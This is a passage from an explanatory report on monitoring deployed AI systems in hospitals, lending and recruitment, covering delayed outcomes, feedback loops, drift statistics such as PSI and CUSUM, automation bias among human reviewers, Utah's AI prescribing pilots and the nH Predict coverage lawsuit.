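An operator can avoid these problems by grading a failure on each criterion separately and using the most severe grade. It might assign the top grade to any failure that could kill or permanently injure one person, any that excludes people because of a protected characteristic, and any that affects more than 1,000 people in a way the operator can't reverse. It should grade repeated small errors from the same cause together, because grading them separately would miss the accumulated harm.

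## How can monitoring reveal a failure before outcomes are known?

The clearest evidence of a failure is an outcome that contradicts the system's output, but operators may not learn of that outcome for months, if ever. Until then, they must rely on indirect signs in the system's logs, inputs and scores, and in samples of its work. Each sign reveals only some kinds of failure, and many are false alarms.

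### Why outcomes come late or never

Suppose a lender judges its credit model by the share of borrowers who default within a year. If a faulty update goes live in January, the lender won't have a full year of results for that month's loans until the following January. By then, at 10,000 loans a month, it will have made 120,000 loans with the faulty model. Missed first payments give an earlier warning, but many borrowers who eventually default pay on time at first.

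Operators cannot observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan or a rejected candidate would have done the job well. A credit model that becomes too strict can therefore seem to improve, because the lender accepts only the safest applicants and sees fewer defaults.

An operator can create some of the missing evidence by accepting a small random share of the people the system would reject. Suppose a lender makes small loans to 200 random applicants just below its cut-off, and the model predicts an average default risk of 8%, or about 16 defaults. If only six borrowers default, the model is very probably too pessimistic about this group. The lender should stay close to the cut-off, because a loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower too. An employer can similarly interview a few random applicants whom its CV tool rejected.

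### How success can look like failure

In hospitals, the outcome is often known, but treatment has changed it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls a model affected in this way a "victim of its own success". It describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure never falls, and the prediction looks wrong.

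Suppose a model correctly predicts that, without extra treatment, 400 of 1,000 patients would develop septic shock, a risk of 40%. Alerts prompt staff to treat all 1,000, which prevents half the cases, so 200 occur. The observed-to-expected ratio is 0.5, and the model seems to overstate the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes, the model will predict a 20% risk for similar patients. With an alert threshold of 30%, staff will no longer receive alerts for them, the extra treatment will stop, and cases will rise from 200 to 400 per 1,000. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns of this effect, and that repeated retraining can make a model's predictions swing back and forth.

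Retraining can also entrench a harmful prediction. In another of Balcarcel and colleagues' examples, a hospital denies a form of life support to patients if a model predicts that their chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the treatment and die. After being retrained on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for the next such patient.

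Stable accuracy therefore does not prove that a model helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that, in the simplified setting it analyses, a model that is well calibrated before and after launch is useless for treatment decisions, because it can't have changed anyone's outcome. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) found that evaluations without data from an actual intervention either need strong assumptions or can at most estimate the best case.

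The most reliable remedy is a trial that gives the alert to randomly chosen wards or hospitals and compares their patients' outcomes with those in the rest. Balcarcel and colleagues acknowledge that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A cheaper step is to run the model silently before launch, so that its predictions can't influence treatment, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's second sepsis model. After launch, the hospital can record whether staff acted on each alert. If they usually did, the model may appear less accurate because treatment prevented the outcomes it predicted.

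### The layers of monitoring

Stanford Health Care, a hospital group in California, monitors whether each AI system runs properly, is still accurate and still benefits patients or staff. Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*).

An operator can answer these questions with six layers of checks. The first uses logs, which are available immediately, and the last uses outcomes, which take the longest to arrive. The table shows which layers would probably reveal each of three faults described earlier.

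| Layer | Laboratory changes the unit of lactate | Vendor update lowers every credit score | Rising interest rates change who defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and version records | No | Show the date, if the vendor records the update | No |
| Input checks | Yes | No | No, if applicants look the same |
| Output distribution | Usually | Yes, if the change is large or lasts | No |
| Fixed test cases | No, if stored cases keep the old unit | Yes | No |
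| Expert review of samples | Yes, if reviewers check the original result | Rarely | Rarely |
| Outcomes | Yes, but late | Partly, and late | Yes, but late |

#### Logs and version records

Logs record when the system ran, how long it took and which errors occurred. The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, uses 17 radiology algorithms of its own, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weekly count for two of them fell to zero. In one case, the description attached to a type of MRI scan had changed, so the routing software no longer recognised the scans and stopped sending them to the algorithm. The algorithm itself had no fault, and it produced no wrong results because it was not running. The team noticed the problem from control charts and a weekly email of run counts. Before Mayo expanded its monitoring in 2024,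 radiologists often had to report missing results themselves.

A long-term average can hide a growing problem. Another Mayo algorithm outlines arteries in the head and neck. Its monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, while the running average stayed below 5%. Staff reported individual failures, but each seemed unique. When the team analysed them together at the annual review, it found that new scanners were producing images too large for the algorithm. When the algorithm failed, specialists had to outline the arteries from scratch, which raised the median time per case from 19 to 44 minutes.

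Version records help explain a sudden change in a system's output. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* points out that the output can change even if the model doesn't, for example when someone alters a threshold, a data connection or the code that prepares the inputs. An operator that stores the version of each component with every output can check whether the change began with an update. If the operator bought the system, it may need a contract that requires the vendor to announce updates.

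Logs cannot show whether a run that finished normally gave the right answer.

#### Input checks

Input checks detect missing values, unusual ranges and new categories by comparing incoming data with the data the system received at launch. Mayo's software raises an alert when a new scanner model appears or a measurement falls outside the range seen before.

When the laboratory changes its lactate unit, the typical reading drops overnight to about a ninth of its previous level. A daily check of the median would show this at once, but a check that only rejects impossible values might not, because a reading of 4 is possible in either unit.

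Input checks can't detect "concept shift", in which the same inputs lead to different outcomes, as when interest rates rise. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes this from a change in the inputs themselves, such as a shift towards younger patients. Input checks also miss any fault present at launch, such as the use of medical costs as a measure of illness.

#### Output distribution and the population stability index

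Lenders often monitor scores with the population stability index (PSI). They divide the scores into bands and compare the share of applicants in each band at launch with the share now:

PSI = sum over all bands of (current share − original share) × ln(current share ÷ original share)

Calculating the index doesn't require outcome data. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) notes that lenders typically calculate it for recent applicants whose repayment is still unknown.

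| Risk band | At launch | Now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and more than 0.25 means a substantial one. The result of 0.063 would therefore raise no warning, even though the high-risk band has grown by half. If the lender refuses everyone in that band, it now refuses 3,000 of every 10,000 applicants instead of 2,000.

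The customary levels also don't account for the number of applicants and bands, a criticism that *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports from earlier research. With 10,000 applicants in each period and three bands, chance would push the index above about 0.001 only 5% of the time, so 0.063 is overwhelming evidence of a change. With 100 applicants in each period, the corresponding limit is about 0.12, so 0.063 could easily be chance. With 100 applicants and ten bands, the index would average about 0.18 even if nothing had changed, so a small lender would get frequent false warnings.

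Results near a warning level are unreliable too. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) describes a simulated change that gave one variable an average stability index above 0.25. In 27.5% of the simulated samples, the index was still below 0.25.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) also warns that a single band can dominate the index. If a band grows from 0.01% of applicants to 3%, that change alone adds 0.17 to the index. A lender should therefore check its refusal rate and the share of applicants in each band, as well as the total.

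Even a reliable population stability index (PSI) doesn't show why scores have shifted. A marketing campaign aimed at students and a coding error can produce the same value. The index can also stay low during a serious failure if some scores rise while others fall, as may have happened at Equifax.

#### Small changes that persist

A weekly check with a fixed limit can miss a small change that lasts. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations from week to week:

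new sum = the larger of 0 and (previous sum + *z* − *k*)

Here *z* is the week's deviation from the normal level, in standard deviations, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds a limit, *h*. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its sepsis alert has started to fire too rarely. It sets *k* to 0.5 and *h* to 4, and counts a shortfall in alerts as a positive deviation.

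| Week | Deviation (*z*) | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0 + 1.2 − 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.7 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.7 + 0.9 − 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.1 + 1.8 − 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 3.4 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 4.5 (alarm) |

No single week is extreme, so a chart with the usual limit of three standard deviations would have raised no alarm. But an average of 1.2 standard deviations below normal over six weeks is very unlikely to be chance.

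The best value for *k* is half the size of the shift the operator wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). A higher *h* reduces false alarms but slows detection. With *h* at 4, the chart takes about eight weeks on average to detect such a shift, and if it monitors both increases and decreases, it gives a false alarm about once every 168 weeks (3.2 years). With *h* at 5, detection takes 10.4 weeks, according to the software company SigmaXL, but false alarms come only about once every nine years.

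These figures assume that the weeks are independent and the normal level is stable. A hospital would have to adjust for the number of patients and the flu season, because otherwise most of the chart's alarms would come from ordinary winter changes.

#### Fixed test cases

An operator can keep a set of cases with known answers and rerun them whenever the vendor updates the system. Because the cases stay the same, any change in the results beyond the system's usual variation must come from the system or its settings.

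Stanford Health Care checks for failures in ChatEHR, its own software for using language models with patient records. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes seven automated tasks, such as finding patients who may be eligible for hospice care. For each new task, the team keeps a set of records with answers that clinicians have agreed on, and reruns the task on them when a vendor updates or withdraws the underlying model. The team also retrieves some of the same patients' records again and compares them with the stored copies, which can reveal a fault in the data supply that tests on the stored copies alone would miss.

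Language models need such tests because vendors can change them at any time. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, now long out of date, took the same radiology exam twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer to 25.5% of the questions. Some of the difference could be random variation, so an operator should run its test set twice before an update to measure that variation. If 6 of 200 test CVs normally get a different result on a second run, but 30 do after the update, the employer has good reason to examine those 30 before using the new version.

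Test cases also go out of date. Mayo's original cases could not have shown how the product would perform on images from a scanner that did not yet exist. A vendor that has the cases can tune the product to them, so the operator should keep at least some private.

#### Expert review of random samples

User feedback is a poor substitute for a random sample. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback on its chat interface, and two-thirds of that feedback was positive. The Stanford team therefore also sampled 10% of conversations from September to December 2025. The sample contained 719 summaries of patient records, which the team checked with an automated method for claims that the records did not support.

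The summaries contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 statements that contradicted the record, compared with 0.74 and 1.75 in the July pilot. The wider launch therefore didn't make the summaries noticeably worse. Half of the 719 summaries had no more than one unsupported claim, so most of the errors were in the other half. The method can't count omissions, so a hospital would still need clinicians to look for them.

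Reviewers also have to see cases that the system did not flag. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions they gave feedback on, but that figure doesn't show how many eligible patients the software missed.

Expert review works less well in lending. A recruiter can judge from a CV whether an applicant meets the requirements, but a loan officer can't tell from an application whether the person will repay. The officer can still check whether the system used the right income and debt figures, and whether the stated reason for a refusal is true.

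#### Outcomes when they arrive

A lender can learn more from early arrears by grouping loans by the month it made them. Suppose 0.5% of borrowers are usually in serious arrears four months after taking out a loan, but 0.9% of January's borrowers are. The lender then has a warning in May, eight months before it has full-year results for those loans. If it combined all its loans, the older ones would hide the change.

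Operators should use the outcomes to check calibration as well as ranking. In a nine-year study of seven kidney injury models, cited by Guan and colleagues, only calibration deteriorated.

Outcomes can also show that an accurate system achieves little. At Stanford, clinicians reviewed the patients ChatEHR flagged for hospice care, and 20% of those they confirmed were then referred to inpatient hospice. The surgical support service saw half of its confirmed candidates. A low rate gives the hospital a reason to check what happens after a correct suggestion, but it isn't necessarily a failure, since patients may decline hospice care or no place may be available.

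### Checking every case with other models

Random samples leave most outputs unchecked. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensemble Monitoring Model, which Stanford researchers developed to check every case before the right answer is known. They trained five models to detect bleeding in the brain on CT scans, the same task as a commercial product. The more of these models that agree with the product, the more confident a radiologist can be in its answer. The method needs only the output from the product, so a hospital can use it without access to the vendor's code or training data.

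The researchers tested it on 2,919 scans with a product cleared by the FDA.

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agree with it | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement was a useful warning, since the product was about four times as likely to be wrong when at least one model disagreed with it. The product and all five models were wrong together in only 4% of scans, but those 138 scans make up 23% of the product's 592 errors. They mostly showed very faint bleeding or features that closely resembled it, which are the cases where a radiologist most needs help.

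Whether the warnings are worthwhile depends on how common bleeding is. When the product reported bleeding, the potential gains in accuracy clearly outweighed the false alarms. When it reported none, and 5% of patients had bleeding, warnings could improve accuracy by only 0.41%, while 1.4% of cases produced a false alarm. These gains assume that radiologists would correct the flagged errors. The study used stored scans and did not test how radiologists would respond.

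Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that performance differed by sex, age and race. Each new use also requires its own labelled data, and the full training set for this one had 18,370 scans. Few hospitals could build such a dataset themselves, so the researchers suggest that policymakers consider requiring vendors to make monitoring possible.

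### Statistical tests instead of rules of thumb

An operator can't tell from a customary warning level, such as a PSI of 0.1, how often it will give a false alarm or miss a real change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should use formal tests with known error rates. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch.

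One proposal is for a hospital to test whether the data have changed and, if so, whether the system has become less accurate. The hospital then looks for the groups of patients affected. The accuracy test checks whether performance has fallen by more than an acceptable amount.

Suppose an alert caught 400 of 500 ill patients (80%) at launch, and the hospital tolerates a fall of up to five percentage points. If the alert later catches 66 of 100, the rate has fallen 14 points, nine more than the hospital tolerates. The *z* is 1.8, above the 1.64 needed for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the hospital has a valid alarm. If the alert instead catches 17 of 25 (68%), the *z* is only 0.7, and the hospital needs more cases. A true fall to 78% should not raise the alarm, however many patients the hospital has, because it is within the tolerance.

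Dolin and colleagues also suggest testing whether errors have become concentrated among particular patients. An alert could become more accurate for men and less accurate for women while its overall accuracy stays the same.

Using a tolerance is a clear improvement on testing for any change, but the tests for accuracy and concept drift still require the correct answers, which arrive late. Dolin and colleagues suggest using substitutes, such as billing codes or early results, but warn that these can be unreliable. Epic's first sepsis model, which relied on billing codes, is an example of this problem. A hospital that tests accuracy only after the data change would also miss a fault present since launch.

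The paper argues for an approach but does not report a hospital trial of it. It also excludes language models, which need other methods because their answers vary and can include invented statements.

### False alarms and harmless drift

Frequent testing produces alarms even when nothing is wrong. A hospital that tests one measure every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it tests 20 measures for each of five patient groups, it should expect about five false alarms every week. Staff who have to investigate them may start to ignore the monitor, as nurses do with a sepsis alert that fires too often.

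CUSUM limits account for repeated checks of one measure, but not for the number of charts. Fifty independent charts that each give a false alarm every 168 weeks will together give one about every three weeks. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control the share of false alarms across many tests. A simpler approach is to choose a few measures linked to serious harm and confirm a borderline result with new data. The hospital shouldn't wait for confirmation when the possible harm is grave and a quick check, such as reading ten patient records, could show whether the problem is real.

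A real change can trigger an alarm even when the model is still working well. A flu outbreak can increase the number of sepsis alerts because more patients have sepsis, and a new branch can bring a bank younger applicants whom its model scores accurately. An expert group hosted by the MHRA advises assessing the speed and severity of drift when deciding how to respond (*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, 2026).

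Drift is common but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found deterioration in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but cautions that this figure does not predict what share of medical products will deteriorate. It recommends finding the cause before retraining. If the laboratory has changed its units, for example, the hospital should convert the readings back, because retraining on them would build the error into the model.

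### Cost and small sites

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national US sample in which only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their AI systems after launch in 2024, and most of those that did lacked continuous checks for drift. IHI, a healthcare improvement institute, reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. It says they should at least set a schedule, specify which figures to report, and define the results that trigger a formal re-evaluation.

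Cost is a large part of the reason. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, supports AI in medicine but asked in Scientific American, "if it increases the cost of care by 20%, is that viable?" Keyes and colleagues also name effort and cost as obstacles for health systems with limited resources, as well as disagreement between departments about what counts as success.

Small operators have too few cases as well as too little money. A hospital with five sepsis cases a month needs 20 months to collect 100, and by then the vendor may have updated the sepsis alert several times. A shared monitoring service could combine results from many sites. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes one, but it has so far been tested only in a simulated feasibility study.

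Even a small site can do the simplest monitoring. One person with a spreadsheet can track how often the system runs, how many inputs are missing and what share of people it flags. Rerunning 50 test cases after an update may take an afternoon. The vendor can compare accuracy across all its customers and should share the results, but the site still needs its own checks because if one laboratory out of 200 changes its units, the vendor's overall figures will barely move.

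## Do human reviewers, complaints and appeals catch failures?

Many hospitals, employers and lenders have a person review an AI system's output before the final decision, and let the people affected complain or appeal. These safeguards catch some failures, but reviewers often accept the system's mistakes, and most people who receive a wrong decision never challenge it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt an automated recommendation without checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced the problem to limited attention after comparing studies from aviation, medicine and the military. People skip the check most often when they have a lot else to think about. Language models may add to the problem because their explanations can be as fluent for wrong answers as for right ones.

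In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 US hospital clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians judged the causes correctly 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions that were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. On those figures, the AI would reduce overall accuracy if more than about one case in five received biased predictions.

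About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction. This should have helped them notice that the biased model was relying on the wrong parts of the image. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small difference from clinicians who saw no explanation could be due to chance.

Other studies of explanations have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. *Investigating the role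 of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that an AI's faulty explanation could lead people without medical training to the right answer when both they and the AI had misread a radiology report. Whether an explanation helps or harms may depend on whether it makes someone reconsider or only makes the output more convincing.

#### Screening job applicants

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), University of Washington researchers found a stronger effect in recruitment. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with simulated AI recommendations that favoured particular racial groups to different degrees. Without AI, or with a neutral one, participants chose White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. With a biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Some followed the bias even though they thought the recommendations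 were poor or unimportant. *BiasLab* (2026) also cites the 90% result as a warning to employers.

The participants were not choosing for a real employer, and professional recruiters might behave differently. The candidates had comparable qualifications, so each choice was defensible on its own. A manager who checked a few of these decisions would probably have found nothing wrong.

#### Physicians and language models

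Training does not reliably stop reviewers from accepting wrong AI advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with help from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the physicians who received correct advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that physicians were more accurate with a model's help but also relied on it when it was wrong.

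*AI Consilium* summarises three trials that compared physicians with and without a language model. In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the 2026 trial, AI advice improved diagnosis whether physicians saw it before or after forming their own opinion. None of the trials showed that a physician with AI reliably did better than the AI alone.

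These results do not make the physician redundant, because the trials used prepared cases in which someone had already selected and written down the relevant facts. In a clinic, the doctor can examine the patient, notice that a medication list is out of date or ask a question the AI did not.

### When does review help?

Seeing an AI's answer can lead reviewers to correct their own errors, but it can also lead them to abandon correct answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI estimate. The researchers checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments with AI, the specialists switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected their own mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38.

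The researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate for wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure did not make specialists give in to wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even experienced reviewers can miss most of them. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. When that rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

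Reviewers are most useful when they have evidence that did not come from the AI. Because a cardiologist heard the conversation with the patient, they can correct a note that records a stomach drug as "plant care". A recruiter who sees only the shortlist can't notice a qualified applicant the tool left out. Operators can make reviewers more likely to catch failures by asking them to record their own judgement before they see the system's, giving them the original data, and allowing enough time to read it.

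### How to read an override rate

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. A low rate can mean that the system is good or that reviewers aren't paying attention. For example, two hospitals could each review 1,000 recommendations and correctly override 20, but reviewers at one could have missed many more errors than reviewers at the other.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
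|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Caught by reviewers | 20 | 20 |
| Missed by reviewers | 0 | 80 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |

A blind second reading can tell these hospitals apart. Another clinician assesses a random sample of the cases without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If the first reviewers' decisions matched the system's recommendation in 98% of cases and the blind readers' in only 88%, the recommendation may be swaying the first reviewers. It may also be correcting their mistakes, so a third expert has to decide who was right when the first reviewer and the blind reader disagree.

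The other method is to plant wrong recommendations among the real ones. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Suppose Hospital B plants 50 errors and its reviewers catch 10. That suggests they catch about 20% of all errors, so the 20 real errors they found point to a total of about 100. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 11% to 33%, so the total could be roughly 60 to 180.

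The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are easier to spot, the hospital will overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. Staff should know that the hospital sometimes runs such tests, and the software must withdraw each planted error before anyone can act on it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a similar test with an AI system for insulin doses. In ten cases, the researchers replaced the AI's explanations with scrambled ones without telling the clinicians, to see whether the clinicians trusted the explanations blindly.

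#### Two ways to count agreement

Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions in Utah, has published early results that show how the rate of physician agreement can depend on the way it is counted. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

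A second review of this kind can only raise the agreement rate. The second physician looked only at the renewals that the first had questioned, and might have objected to some that the first had approved.

The system referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals too cautious. The first physician disagreed with the system on about 15% of all requests, questioning the renewal in 6% and finding the referral unnecessary in 9%. The operator should report these two figures separately, because an unnecessary referral mainly wastes time, while a wrong renewal can injure someone.

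In State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board, officials say reviewers agree with the AI as often as with one another. Agreement among reviewers is a better benchmark than 100% agreement, but the result is reassuring only if the reviewers decided before seeing the AI's answer. The state has begun an independent evaluation. In an early update, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk".

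### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults answer a questionnaire and submit photos of their face. The system can prescribe only approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. Physicians review less of its work as the pilot goes on.

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
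|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to about 500 | Review every prescription afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Review a sample |

Accounts of the review schedule differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, reports reviews at least weekly in the second stage and a 10% sample each month in the third. Physicians will also review every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

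The more prescriptions the physicians review, the rarer the errors they can expect to find. If a share *p* of prescriptions contain an error, the chance that a random sample of *n* prescriptions includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Prescriptions reviewed | 1 in 20 is wrong | 1 in 100 is wrong | 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
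| 500 | over 99.9% | 99% | 39% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

The first stage will almost certainly reveal a common error but will probably miss one that affects one patient in 1,000. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be almost 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be 0.6%.

The figures in the table also hold only if the physician recognises every error. If the physician catches only half, the chance of finding a 1-in-100 error among 100 prescriptions falls from 63% to 39%. Two physicians who each catch half of the errors independently would raise that chance to 53%. ABC News reports that two physicians will review each case in the first stage, while ASCO AI in Oncology mentions one.

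In the third stage, reviewers check a 10% sample, which leaves nine out of ten wrong prescriptions unread. The sample can still reveal a recurring fault, but it can't protect every patient. Reviewing every reported side effect finds rare injuries more efficiently, provided that patients report them. This limited review is easier to accept for acne than it would be for blood thinners, because acne treatments carry less risk.

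Physicians who approve prescriptions without much thought make the agreement target easier to meet. The target also gives a disagreement about the strength of a cream the same weight as a missed skin cancer. Blind readings and a severity grade for each disagreement would make it a better test.

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla must also send the state monthly reports, including any outcomes it has observed. The company's agreement with the state, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output.

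### The dispute over nH Predict

Human review can also fail because staff have a reason not to disagree with a tool's output. That is one of the allegations about nH Predict, a tool developed by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database to predict how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict to override doctors and deny care to members of its Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the US public health insurance programme for older people.

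According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT cited internal documents in which managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, adds in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If so, a low override rate would mainly show that staff were protecting their jobs.

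UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In a statement quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, it said that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company bases coverage decisions on the government's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 a judge allowed the breach of contract claims to proceed (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). The plan documents said that clinicians would make coverage decisions, so the case depends largely on whether they did, according to *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to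 hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence on that question. In their August *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs opposed a new defence by UnitedHealth against their claim that members had overpaid for insurance.

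#### What do successful appeals prove?

The nH Predict lawsuit alleges that about 90% of appeals against the denials succeeded, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Potter explains that the lawsuit is the source of the 90% error rate that news stories and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict.

On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, 18 of them successful. The other 9,980 denials might all be correct or all be wrong, so the overall error rate could be anything from 0.2% to almost 100%. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case fewer than 90% of all denials would be wrong. Very sick patients with no family to help them may be less likely to appeal, even when their case is just as strong.

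A successful appeal doesn't always prove that the first decision was wrong, because the patient may have supplied new evidence. It also doesn't show that the AI caused the error, since a staff member could have made the same mistake without it.

Appeals give better evidence when more people use them. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Insurers therefore reversed at least 300,000 decisions, or nearly one denial in ten. These figures cover decisions made with and without AI, and nobody knows how many of the other 2.8 million denials would have been upheld on appeal.

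An insurer could estimate how many unappealed denials were wrong by having independent clinicians review a random sample of them without being told the original decision. If 40 of 200 were wrong, the error rate would be about 20%, and likely between 15% and 26%. Across the 9,980 unappealed denials in the example, about 2,000 patients would have been wrongly refused care, compared with the 18 found through appeals.

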